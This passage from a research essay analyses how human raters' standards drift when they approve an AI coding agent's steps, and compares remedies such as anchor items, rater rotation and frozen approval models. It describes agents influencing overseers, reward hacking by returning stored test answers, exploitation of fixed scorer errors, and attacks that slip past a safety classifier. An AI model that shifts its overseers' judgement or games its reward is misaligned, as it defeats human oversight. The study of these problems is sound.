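| Bob as he is at each step, with a ban on changing him | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
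| Every version of Bob that could exist | Leaves him alone |

The final standard gives the strongest reason to convert him. Looking back, Bob the believer scores even the first exposure at 100, so three exposures total 300, while leaving him alone for three steps totals 30. Converting him scores higher even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to this objective, because raters compare responses after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone has already influenced their judgment.

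The first standard avoids this problem, but it would also discard what the coding rater learned in March. If Bob started as a believer, it would keep him one, which is a form of lock-in. It also doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but once he becomes a poet, he hates it.

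The standard the coding rater would have reached without the agent is the one she would have reached with a reference agent. It would include anything she learned from a security course, but not what she learned from the crash if the reference agent never hid errors in that way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using this objective means giving up on the system helping people to improve.

Step-by-step approval uses the current standard. It takes in the lesson of the crash immediately, along with the tolerance for thin tests.

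We cannot tell from the scores alone which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the same influence look desirable. For example, the conspiracy theories could instead be warnings about an unsafe software library. The rater finds the first warning a nuisance and scores it at −100. She then looks into it, finds it is right, and scores every later warning at 100. Her scores match Bob's, but she has learned something true and had a chance to check it.

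### A test that every version must accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to allow some influence without deciding which influence is legitimate. A policy $\pi$ passes their test if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score when version $\theta$ judges every step. If several policies pass, the system uses one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that leaves some version of the person worse off than if the system did not exist.

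The main objection is that the test can rule out everything except inaction, as it does for Bob. Bob the non-believer scores each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, so even one exposure fails the test, however much Bob the believer would enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues concede the point but reply that if no action passes, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

That reply is reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but less so for one that teaches. The test also counts every version of the overseer that some policy could produce, including versions that never occur. If some agent could make the coding rater hostile to all machine-written code, that hostile version could veto every useful agent.

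A narrower test would compare the trained agent with the reference agent using only two versions of the coding rater, from January and June. An agent that stopped hiding errors would pass if the June rater preferred its code and the January rater, who had never noticed the problem, was indifferent. An agent that wrote much longer comments would fail, because the January rater disliked them. But if the January rater had liked silent error handling because it looked tidy, the agent that stopped hiding errors would fail too, despite having improved. Agreement between the two versions is useful evidence that a change in the agent is good, but disagreement doesn't show which version is right.

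### Anchor items

Organisations that score exam essays face a simpler problem, because they don't want raters to revise the criteria during scoring. ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions exam, wants each rater to apply the rubric "in the same way every time" (ETS, 2010). *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (2019) describes rater drift as changes in how raters interpret and use established criteria. Calibration sets help control this drift by testing whether raters understand the rubric and can score accurately across the whole scale.

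The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes another common method, which is to mix essays that experts have already scored among the live ones. Raters who disagree with the experts too often may lose the job or have to retrain, and others may rescore their work. This makes sense when the rubric is final. But it might send the coding rater for retraining because she noticed a bug that the experts missed.

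An essay of this kind is an anchor item, an output with a known earlier score that a rater judges again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops the method for companies that use one language model to judge the outputs of another. When the scores fall, either the model being judged has got worse or the judge has changed. Li's monitor keeps a fixed set of outputs with human scores. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human one. New outputs from the model being judged cannot affect this gap, but a change in the judge can.

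To decide when the gap has moved, the monitor keeps the accounts of an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has become harsher:

$$W_n=\prod_{i\le n}\big(1+\lambda_i(\tilde q_0-\tilde g_i)\big)$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the latest gap, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $\tilde q_0$ is the average gap before monitoring began, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the new gap is known. If the judge has not changed, the gambler has no expected profit, so the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. For a judge with one scoring criterion, the two gamblers together have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm at 40, however often people check. By contrast, when Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new observation, it raised false alarms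 in 75 per cent of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li tested the monitor on two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge got a stricter prompt, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. If the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge also makes the evidence about the product unreliable.

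People are harder to test in this way. A rater may recognise an anchor, or score it by comparison with what she has just seen, as the trainers of the virtual dog seem to have done. Old anchors also test only how she judges old outputs. If she has become lenient only towards the agent's new style of code, she may still score every January anchor as she did in January.

The choice of anchors can also make it look as if a standard has moved when it hasn't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which scoring is so unreliable that any response is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 when rescored. If 10 of the anchors first got a 1 and 90 got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the raters seem to have become stricter. With 80 ones and 20 twos, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters seem more lenient.

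Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy requires a second score given at the same time as the first. Suppose two raters scored each anchor in January, and the second approved 85 per cent of the steps that the first had approved. If raters in June also approve 85 per cent of those steps, there is no sign of drift, even though the first rater approved all of them. In their simulations, this kind of comparison worked, but the usual comparison of old and new scores did not.

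### Hidden repeats

Raters can also be compared with their earlier selves if they unknowingly score some of the same items again under new identifiers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) used such hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become common in research papers. Two annotators labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, each of which repeated 40 of its early items later on. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label.

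An annotator who finds a case difficult may answer differently each time, so the changed labels alone are not evidence of drift. Drift would make most changes go in the same direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither result shows a trend, but the test could only have detected a strong one. With seven such changes, all seven would have to go the same way to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

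The repeated items also couldn't reveal changes between batches, because each was repeated within the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, with no trend within either batch. The first annotator's rate was about 11.5 per cent in both batches but 17.9 per cent in another set of 2026 uses labelled later. Zamaraeva and colleagues think this fits growing sensitisation, though the sets contained different items, which may explain some of the rise. To detect drift over months, a company therefore needs to repeat items after months as well as within a session.

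### An audit of rater states

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit that can start from logs of past judgements. Training receives preferences averaged over the states that raters were in. Suppose raters normally prefer one response to another with probability $p_0$, but a fraction $f$ of judgements come from raters in a state that raises this probability by $\delta$. The average is then

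$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta$$

If $p_0$ is 50 per cent, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the average is 53 per cent. Hiring more raters, even ones who are independent of one another, doesn't remove the extra 3 points if the same share of the new judgements is made in that state.

Training can magnify a small shift of this kind. A move from 50 to 53 per cent changes the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses by about 0.12. In an idealised model of training, this multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda=0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

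The audit would check whether raters' preferences change with time on task or over calendar time, or shift abruptly when the guidelines change. If such a pattern disappeared after adjusting for the topic, the model version and the scoring rubric, there would be less reason to attribute it to rater states. One of the paper's five testable predictions is that raters will increasingly prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally as their exposure to the material builds up. The other four concern the outputs of trained models, such as their replies to users in distress. The paper also proposes a pilot study, which has no results yet.

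In an audit for drift caused by the agent, adjusting for the model version can remove the effect the audit is meant to detect if newer versions of the agent changed the raters.

Changes that all raters share are also hard to detect from ratings alone. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analyse 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers scored the same batches, so Zhang and Esposito could measure the difference between their scores, 0.79 standard deviations, and adjust for who did the scoring. The stricter reviewer joined partway through. Over the whole study, the average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month without the adjustment, and by 0.102 with it. But Zhang and Esposito concede that if both reviewers' standards had drifted together, the result would look the same as a change in the agent.

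### Fresh raters and a 2-by-2 comparison

Fresh raters who have never worked with the agent can help to reveal a shared drift. They and the experienced raters score a random mixture of old and new outputs, without knowing which are which. Suppose they approve these percentages:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 60 | 63 |
| Experienced raters | 68 | 78 |

When the experienced raters were new, they too approved 60 per cent of the old outputs. They now approve 78 per cent of the new ones, so the company's records show a gain of 18 points. The comparison divides this gain into three parts:

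$$78-60=\underbrace{(63-60)}_{3}+\underbrace{(68-60)}_{8}+\underbrace{\big[(78-68)-(63-60)\big]}_{7}$$

The outputs have improved by 3 points according to the fresh raters' standard. Another 8 points come from the experienced raters' general leniency, since they approve that many more of the same old outputs. The remaining 7 points are extra leniency towards the new style. January anchors could reveal the general leniency but not the extra 7 points.

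This calculation assumes that the fresh raters judge as the experienced ones did at the start, so they need similar backgrounds and the original guidelines. If they learn from guidelines that senior raters have since loosened, they will share some of the team's drift, and the comparison will understate it.

The extra leniency is also the hardest part to measure, because its estimate depends on all four percentages. With 500 independent judgements in each cell, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could be zero. With 2,000, the margin is about 4 points.

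Even with perfect measurements, the company would have to decide whose standard to use. By the experienced raters' standard, the outputs have improved by 10 points, from 68 to 78. Calling only 3 of those points real improvement assumes that the fresh raters are right.

### Checks against known answers

The extra 7 points could still be learning, since learning and unwanted drift can produce identical approval rates. If the new version of the agent divides its work into very short functions, a fresh rater may suspect that something is missing, while an experienced one has seen hundreds of these functions work. That would be learning. It would be drift if the new version instead added confidently worded summaries and the experienced raters had stopped opening the files.

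To find out, the company needs new outputs whose quality it has established independently, for example through hidden tests or a thorough review by engineers. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, of which 800 are sound and 200 flawed:

| | Sound steps approved | Flawed steps approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 560 | 70 | 63% |
| Experienced raters, if they have learned | 740 | 40 | 78% |
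| Experienced raters, if they have become careless | 620 | 160 | 78% |

Raters who have learned approve more sound steps and fewer flawed ones than the fresh raters do. Careless raters also approve more sound steps, but they approve more than twice as many flawed ones. Comparing these approval rates on new outputs covers the whole 15-point difference between the two groups. Repeating the comparison on old outputs would show whether the 8 points of general leniency are also learning, which helps to isolate the extra 7.

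Comparing a person's answers with the correct ones can also show when someone who was improving starts to get worse. Mou and colleagues describe a worker in the photo-sorting data whose accuracy rose at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell and partly recovered. Without the correct labels, they could not have told from the worker's answers which changes were improvements.

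Where there is no answer key, later events can provide weaker evidence. In Zhang and Esposito's study, support tickets about the interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the view that the improvement in the adjusted ratings was real. But the mix of candidates was changing, and their willingness to complain may have been changing too, so Zhang and Esposito use the tickets only as evidence of the direction of the change.

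A company that runs such checks should keep the results out of the agent's reward for the checked steps. Otherwise approval depends on outcomes again, as it did in the version of the loan experiment where the hacking came back.

Some standards have no correct answer to check against. Zamaraeva and colleagues defined an annoying phrase as one that annoyed the annotator, so an annotator who becomes more easily annoyed does not become more or less accurate. Rubric writers can reduce the problem by asking about events where possible. Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen, but differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays, which required judging how long a pause was too long. Reviewers of code could similarly be asked whether a comment merely repeats the code. How much commentary is pleasant to read is a matter of taste, so the company has to choose whose taste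 to follow.

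## Rotating the raters

A company that finds its raters growing lenient can move them to other work and bring in new ones. Rater rotation, which limits how long one person judges one agent, could help in two ways. It could stop an agent from benefiting from a change it caused in a rater's standards, because someone else would be judging by then. It could also limit how much any rater's standards change, because she would leave early. Having raters swap agents every week might achieve only the first, since no agent would keep the raters it had made more lenient, but the raters could all continue to grow more lenient.

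### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to counter the outer loops that led short-sighted learners to fail their unit tests. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of an environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. With ten learners, each one returns to a given copy only after ten steps. If the outer loop selects among the learners more often than every ten steps, no learner encounters the effects of its own actions before the next selection.

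With swapping, the later benefit of cooperating in the game against one's own last move goes to a different learner. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1, the defector that follows it earns 1/2, and the remaining defectors earn −1/2. Selection therefore removes the cooperator, which it would have favoured without swapping.

Context swapping brought results on both unit tests close to those of learners with no outer loop. It also worked for Q-learning, which had sometimes failed without an outer loop. With swapping, no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The exceptions were small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that selection soon fills a small population with copies of one learner, so the learner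 that receives a benefit often has the same policy as the one that gave up reward to produce it.

Swapping failed in the simulated news service, even though there were enough environments for the interval between selections. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far population-based training changed the users, and it made ordinary learners learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the 20 audiences start out identical and then diverge, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another.

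### One policy and many raters

The two versions of the coding agent show what swapping could do for a rating team. Each week with version B made its raters 0.04 more lenient, and B won in week 4 by 0.88 to 0.80. Suppose the two teams now trade versions every week, and that a rater's leniency applies to all the work she sees:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
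| Version B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Version A now wins every week, because it benefits from much of the leniency that B creates. Swapping spreads the change in the raters across both teams without reducing the total. After four weeks, each team has become 0.08 more lenient, whereas without swapping B's team would have moved by 0.16 and A's team not at all.

The result also depends on A being able to benefit from the raters' leniency. If raters become lenient only towards B's confident summaries, A stays at 0.80, and B matches it in week 3 and leads from week 5.

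Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies of the environment do not influence one another. Raters break this assumption when they discuss cases or work from guidelines that a colleague has edited. More fundamentally, step-by-step approval usually trains a single policy. A hundred raters may be judging a hundred runs of the coding agent at once, but every run uses the same weights. If a rater moves to another run, her leniency still benefits the same policy rather than a competitor. The shared policy can also make raters drift together even if they have never spoken.

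Context swapping can therefore protect a company's choice between versions of an agent, but it doesn't help a company that has only one version and moves its raters from task to task.

### Rotation against bribery

Governments rotate officials for a similar reason. A firm that bribes an official is partly investing in a relationship, and the investment is worth less if someone else handles the next case. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this with a 30-round game played mostly by students. In each round, a player acting as a firm could offer up to 9 talers, the game's currency, to a player acting as an official, who received triple the amount if she accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, worth 36 talers to each of them, and a manipulated one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to her. The manipulated decision cost each of the 16 other players 3 talers. Every accepted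 bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

When the pairs changed at random every round, the average offer was 1.65 talers, compared with 2.93 for fixed pairs in an earlier experiment. Harmful decisions due to bribery fell by two thirds. Firms still offered bribes in about a third of the rounds.

Later experiments mostly agree, although whose behaviour rotation changes depends on the design. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials from both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them.

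Partial rotation may not be enough. Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, studied a game in which a firm reports its emissions, a verifier checks the report and an official can check it again. Full rotation made firms and verifiers more honest, but two forms of partial rotation did not. A company that rotates its raters but keeps the same senior reviewers for years might likewise gain less than it expects.

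These experiments studied deals in which both sides know what they want from each other. A rater who has got used to thin tests expects no favour for being lenient, so ending her relationship with the agent takes away no incentive. Rotation can therefore help with habituation only by shortening her exposure to such tests.

### Fresh raters in the drift model

In the comment example, the rater's standard rises by 0.01 lines per step. If a new rater takes over every 50 steps and starts from the original standard, no rater's standard rises by more than 0.5 lines.

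Newcomers rarely start from the original standard, because they learn the job from guidelines, worked examples and colleagues. Let $D_n$ be the shift of the $n$th rater when she leaves, and $h$ the share of her predecessor's shift that she takes over at the start. Then

$$D_n=hD_{n-1}+0.5,\qquad \text{with limit}\quad \frac{0.5}{1-h}\quad\text{if } h<1$$

If each newcomer adopts 80 per cent of the previous rater's shift, successive raters leave with shifts of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.22 lines, and the shift approaches 2.5. Near that limit, each newcomer starts 2 lines above the original standard and adds another half line. If newcomers adopt the whole shift, it grows without limit, and ten raters who each stay for 50 steps together drift as far as one who stays for 500.

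| Scheme | Shift after 500 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One rater throughout | 5 lines | None |
| New rater every 50 steps, nothing inherited | 0.5 lines | 0.5 lines |
| New rater every 50 steps, 80 per cent inherited | 2.2 lines | 2.5 lines |
| New rater every 50 steps, everything inherited | 5 lines | None |
| New rater every 25 steps, 80 per cent inherited | 1.2 lines | 1.25 lines |
| New rater every 50 steps, 60 per cent inherited | 1.2 lines | 1.25 lines |

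Halving raters' tenure has the same effect on the limit as reducing the inherited share from 80 to 60 per cent. But it also doubles the number of people a company must recruit and train, so improving what newcomers learn from may be cheaper.

The agent can also pass a shift in standards from one rater to the next. The figures above assume that it adapts to each newcomer at once. If it instead closes only 5 per cent of the gap to the most approved output at each step, a newcomer with the original standard begins by reading code written for her predecessor's taste, which pulls her own standard up faster. Slow training roughly halves the drift with a single rater, but with rotation that advantage disappears after a few handovers, and each rater again leaves with a standard about 0.5 lines above the original, even if nobody has told her anything.

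### What newcomers take over

The 80 per cent is an invented number, but experiments on chains of people suggest when the true share is likely to be high. In *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Eve (2014) introduced two different solutions to a task and then gradually replaced the participants. Some participants believed that the final payoff of a new solution would be hard to predict, while others knew that it would follow directly from the solution they produced. The payoffs were the same for both groups. The original solutions lasted through several generations of replacements among participants who felt uncertain, but the others quickly diluted them by experimenting.

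A rater in step-by-step approval is more like the uncertain participants, because she has to score each step before anyone knows how it turns out. She has little evidence to check what her predecessors told her, so she has reason to keep it.

A handover can also create rules that nobody intended. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes chains of four generations that began with short stories about an imaginary island. One story warned that purple berries were poisonous to yellow creatures. New norms could emerge as the material passed down the chain. Similarly, after three handovers, a senior rater's remark that small helper functions seldom break could become a rule that they need no tests.

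Financial regulators disagree about whether replacing the lead auditor is enough. US rules require companies to change the partner who leads their audit but not the audit firm, while European regulators require both, according to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*. A company that buys its ratings from a vendor could similarly change both the individual raters and the vendor. The new raters would not be shaped by the old vendor's training material and office habits, but they would still use any guidelines that the company wrote itself.

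### Inspectors who come back

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) used restaurant inspections in Florida to study what happens when one person judges the same subject repeatedly. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention the first time.

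*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, found a smaller effect in 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. When at least one auditor had been to the factory before, the audit team recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The comparison adjusted for how many audits each factory had already had, because factories tend to improve between audits. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the difference arose from lenient auditors going back to well-run factories.

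Neither study had an independent count of actual violations. A returning auditor may overlook real problems out of familiarity, or she may know that an apparent problem is harmless. The factory data can't distinguish these explanations, and Short and colleagues say they could not identify the mechanism.

Their data also show that replacing people sacrifices useful experience. Teams recorded more violations when their longest-serving member had more experience, though each extra year added less. By their estimates, a team whose most senior auditor has five years' service finds roughly a quarter more violations than a team of complete beginners. That difference is far larger than the 4 per cent lost when an auditor returns. Teams also recorded about one extra violation for every seven additional courses their best-trained member had taken. On these figures, the best arrangement is to move experienced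 auditors between factories rather than replace them with new recruits.

For a rating company, this would mean moving an experienced rater to a different agent. The move works if the new agent has different habits, but it may help little if that agent comes from the same model family and also writes long comments and thin tests.

### Audit partners and the five-year limit

Evidence from financial auditing is less favourable to rotation. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,333 US clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. US rules let a lead partner serve a client for up to five years in a row. On nearly every measure, including inspection findings and unusual accounting estimates, audit quality neither declined over the five years nor improved when a new partner arrived. However, companies announced more corrections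 to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which fits the idea that newcomers notice old mistakes.

These data can't rule out harm from long tenure, because no partner could stay much beyond five years. That limit may be short enough to prevent a decline in audit quality. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) cites older Australian research, from before the country limited tenure, in which quality fell once a partner had served more than seven years.

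Their own study covers 25,756 yearly accounts of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023. Quality again stayed the same when the partner changed within one audit firm. When the company changed its audit firm, quality improved only from the second year on. Newcomers may need the first year to learn how the client works. In US interviews that Biswas and colleagues summarise, partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully.

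Audit firms spend time and money to keep handovers smooth. Gipper and colleagues found that lead partners worked more hours in their first year with a client. At large, complex clients, the extra hours came a year earlier, which suggests the next partner was already shadowing the outgoing one. This extra work is part of the reason quality doesn't visibly drop after rotation, so a rating company that skipped it could not expect the same outcome.

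### Years of tenure and minutes of habituation

A five-year limit covers only about five annual audits of one client. The median lead partner in the US data spent 293 hours a year on a client, or nearly 1,500 hours over a full term. The coding rater may spend fewer hours than that on her twelve thousand steps, but she makes thousands of similar decisions in that time.

People can get used to things much faster than any tenure limit would allow for. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were much less likely to block a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. The restaurant inspectors were less thorough by their second visit. If raters habituate at roughly the testers' speed, replacing them every month would prevent very little of the decline, because each new rater would go through it on their first day.

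A strict limit of 50 steps per rater is hardly practical either. Twelve thousand steps would take 240 stints, and no rater would stay long enough to trace a crash in March to a step they approved in February. Raters would also never learn which shortcuts cause trouble later, and non-myopic approval depends on that knowledge.

Rotating raters frequently adds another problem, because people differ in strictness from the start, as the two reviewers of the interview agent did. If each newcomer has a noticeably different standard, the agent keeps adapting to a new person's taste, and the differences between raters may be larger than the drift that rotation prevents. Using several raters at once and replacing them one at a time makes the transition smoother, but each newcomer then judges work that the agent has adapted to her colleagues' standards.

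### Sessions, handovers and returning raters

A company can set session length separately from a rater's tenure. Short sessions with breaks should reduce fatigue and perhaps habituation within a day. Mixing in work from other agents might also help by making each agent's habits less familiar. A tenure limit of several months is better suited to slow changes that a night's rest does not undo. Raters' scores on anchor items could guide both choices. If the scores shift within an hour, the sessions are too long, and if they shift only over months, the tenure limit matters more.

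When an outgoing rater overlaps with her replacement, she can pass on her habits as well as her knowledge. She can explain how the program works and which modules are fragile, but if she also shows the newcomer which steps to approve, she passes on her standard. One compromise is for the newcomer to score a batch of steps using the original guidelines before she sees any of her predecessor's scores. The two can then discuss their disagreements, and the company can use the same batch to estimate how far the outgoing rater has drifted.

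If the most experienced raters train newcomers, the inherited share is likely to be high, because those raters have had the longest exposure to the agent. Trainers who don't rate this agent could instead teach from steps that engineers have evaluated independently. Their material would include the lesson about silent error handling, for example, along with the crash report that supports it. A rule without such evidence, such as the one that tests are optional for small functions, would be left out until somebody had checked it.

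Outgoing raters may also work more carefully if they know someone will replace them. Biswas and colleagues describe research on Chinese companies in which auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's final year and again in the new partner's first. The departing partners may have worried that a successor would embarrass them by finding their mistakes. Raters might read more closely in their last weeks if they knew that the next person would rescore some of the steps they had scored.

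Finally, a company has to decide whether former raters may return. US audit partners must stay away from a client for five years and EU partners for three, while Australia raised its minimum from two years to three and then to five. In the drift model, a returning rater is like a newcomer who inherits part of her own old shift. If she loses half of it during each break, stints of 50 steps lead to a limit of 1 line. If she loses only a fifth, the limit is 2.5 lines, the same as for newcomers who inherit 80 per cent. The length of the break therefore matters less than how much of the shift remains when she returns. A company can test that by giving her the same anchor items before she leaves and when she comes back.

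## Freezing the approval model

Rotation shortens each rater's exposure to the agent, but raters still change while the agent learns. A company can avoid this by collecting the human judgements first, training an approval model on them, and freezing the model's weights, instructions and memory before using it to score every step.

### Fitting and fixing the model

The usual method, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* sets out for whole responses, works for single steps too. The agent proposes two possible next steps, $y_0$ and $y_1$, for the same task and history $x$, and a rater picks the better one. The company takes a language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single score, $R(x,y)$. It then adjusts the weights until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the formula

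$$\mathbb{P}(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

If the model scores one step at 1.2 and another at 0.2, it predicts that raters will pick the first 73 per cent of the time. If they pick it less often, fitting the model to their choices narrows the gap between the scores. When the predictions are good enough, the company stops adjusting the model's weights and starts training the agent on its scores.

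The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If a rater becomes equally generous towards every step, she still makes the same choices, and the model is unaffected. But the model will reflect changes that affect which step she prefers, such as a liking for long comments. A model fitted to her numerical scores would reflect both kinds of change.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against approval that depends on outcomes. This also applies to a learned approval model, so its inputs may include the task, the work so far and the proposed step, but nothing that happens after that step.

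### What freezing removes

In Carroll and colleagues' notation, a frozen model has $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t$ whatever the agent does, so no output can influence the scorer during training. In the comment example, a model fitted when the rater's standard was 10 lines per hundred would most approve of 10.2, and the agent would keep producing that amount. Someone who read all this code would drift by at most 0.2 lines, because the outputs would stay at 10.2 as she got used to them. Her drift would not affect the agent.

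Freezing also keeps comparisons between versions of the agent consistent, as long as the company uses the frozen model's scores and not those of the agent's regular raters.

The scorer's inputs matter as well as its weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that reads the agent's hidden states, the internal activity behind each output, along with the text. The method also keeps updating the reward model, but even with fixed weights, such a scorer could give the same step different scores in January and June because the agent's hidden states had changed.

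### A steady classifier with steady errors

In Anthropic's comparison from August 2026, the automated classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers who got used to permission prompts. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

A flat rate is not evidence of good judgement, since a classifier that blocked nothing would also have one. This classifier missed 11 per cent of the commands and was as likely to miss one at the start of a session as at the end. People would not have made up for these misses, since the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

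Nobody in that study was training an agent to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came closer to such a test when it spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and looking for ones that succeeded. The classifier missed 12 per cent of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. An agent in training can make far more attempts, and it earns a reward whenever one succeeds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

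### The raters' earlier shifts

A frozen model preserves whatever standard its raters had when they made their judgements. Suppose the company fits the model in June to the choices of the coding rater, who has learned to reject steps that hide errors but has also come to accept thin tests. The model learns both preferences and applies them for as long as it is used. A model fitted to her January choices would reward thorough tests, but it would also reward the agent for hiding errors.

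Before fitting the approval model, the company has to separate what the overseer has learned from the bad habit she has picked up, for example by having engineers check a sample of her judgements against known answers. No choice of freeze date will separate the two.

### Errors that stay in place

Many of a human rater's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next, but a frozen model repeats its mistakes exactly, which makes them easier to exploit. Suppose a hundred possible steps are equally good, and the scorer's errors are random with a typical size of 0.1. The highest-scoring step is then overrated by about 0.25 on average. If the errors were new each time, a different step would usually score highest, and the agent would learn nothing consistent from them. A frozen model overrates the same step every time, so training reinforces that step.

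*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports that, in the first round of training, a policy trained on a fixed reward model initially improved, but its quality collapsed as it moved further from its starting point. A language model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, and the reward models fitted to its choices had only 70 or 160 million. By the simulated labeller's standard, the policy's quality ended below zero.

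Myopic optimization doesn't prevent this, because exploiting a scoring error often takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues mention one such hack in their programming task, where the agent could write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. A human rater who has been fooled by this several times may eventually notice it, but a frozen model that fails to detect it once will keep failing to detect it. In the grid world with the blocked camera, approval with very large random errors was worse at preventing hacking than no approval at all.

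### Ageing

A frozen model also becomes less reliable as the agent changes. It learned from comparisons of January's outputs. If the agent has since started to divide its work into very short functions, the model has to score a style that those comparisons didn't include.

In the iterated RLHF simulations, the distribution of the reward model's scores became more like that of the simulated labeller's scores as the policy approached the kind of output the reward model had learned from. The two distributions became less alike once the policy moved past that kind of output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in a system where one model writes critiques and another scores them. A scorer fitted to early critiques may be poorly calibrated for later ones, so the method refits the scorer at every training iteration.

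Refitting the approval model that often defeats the purpose of freezing it. But a company can at least measure how much the agent's current outputs differ from those in the fitting data, and treat a large difference as a warning that the model needs checking.

### Lock-in

Keeping a standard fixed is harmless while the standard is good, but it becomes lock-in when there is a good reason to change the standard and the model can't. For example, if the company froze the coding rater's approval model in February, the model will keep rewarding steps that hide errors even after she traces the March crash to one of those steps.

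Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The initial-reward objective, which scores every later step by the person's first standard, is the closest to a frozen model. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the early preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They add that retraining the reward model from time to time may not solve the problem, because a person locked into unhealthy patterns may sincerely ask for more of the same.

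Their analysis concerns agents that add up scores over many steps. Such an agent might accept low scores for a while to reach a situation that scores highly under the old standard, even if getting there changes the person. A one-step agent has no reason to do this, but it still chooses the step that scores highest under the old standard, and this can be enough to restore that standard in the person. Suppose Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the model is frozen and later happens to lose his belief. Showing him another conspiracy theory still scores 100, so the agent does it, and that single exposure makes him a believer again.

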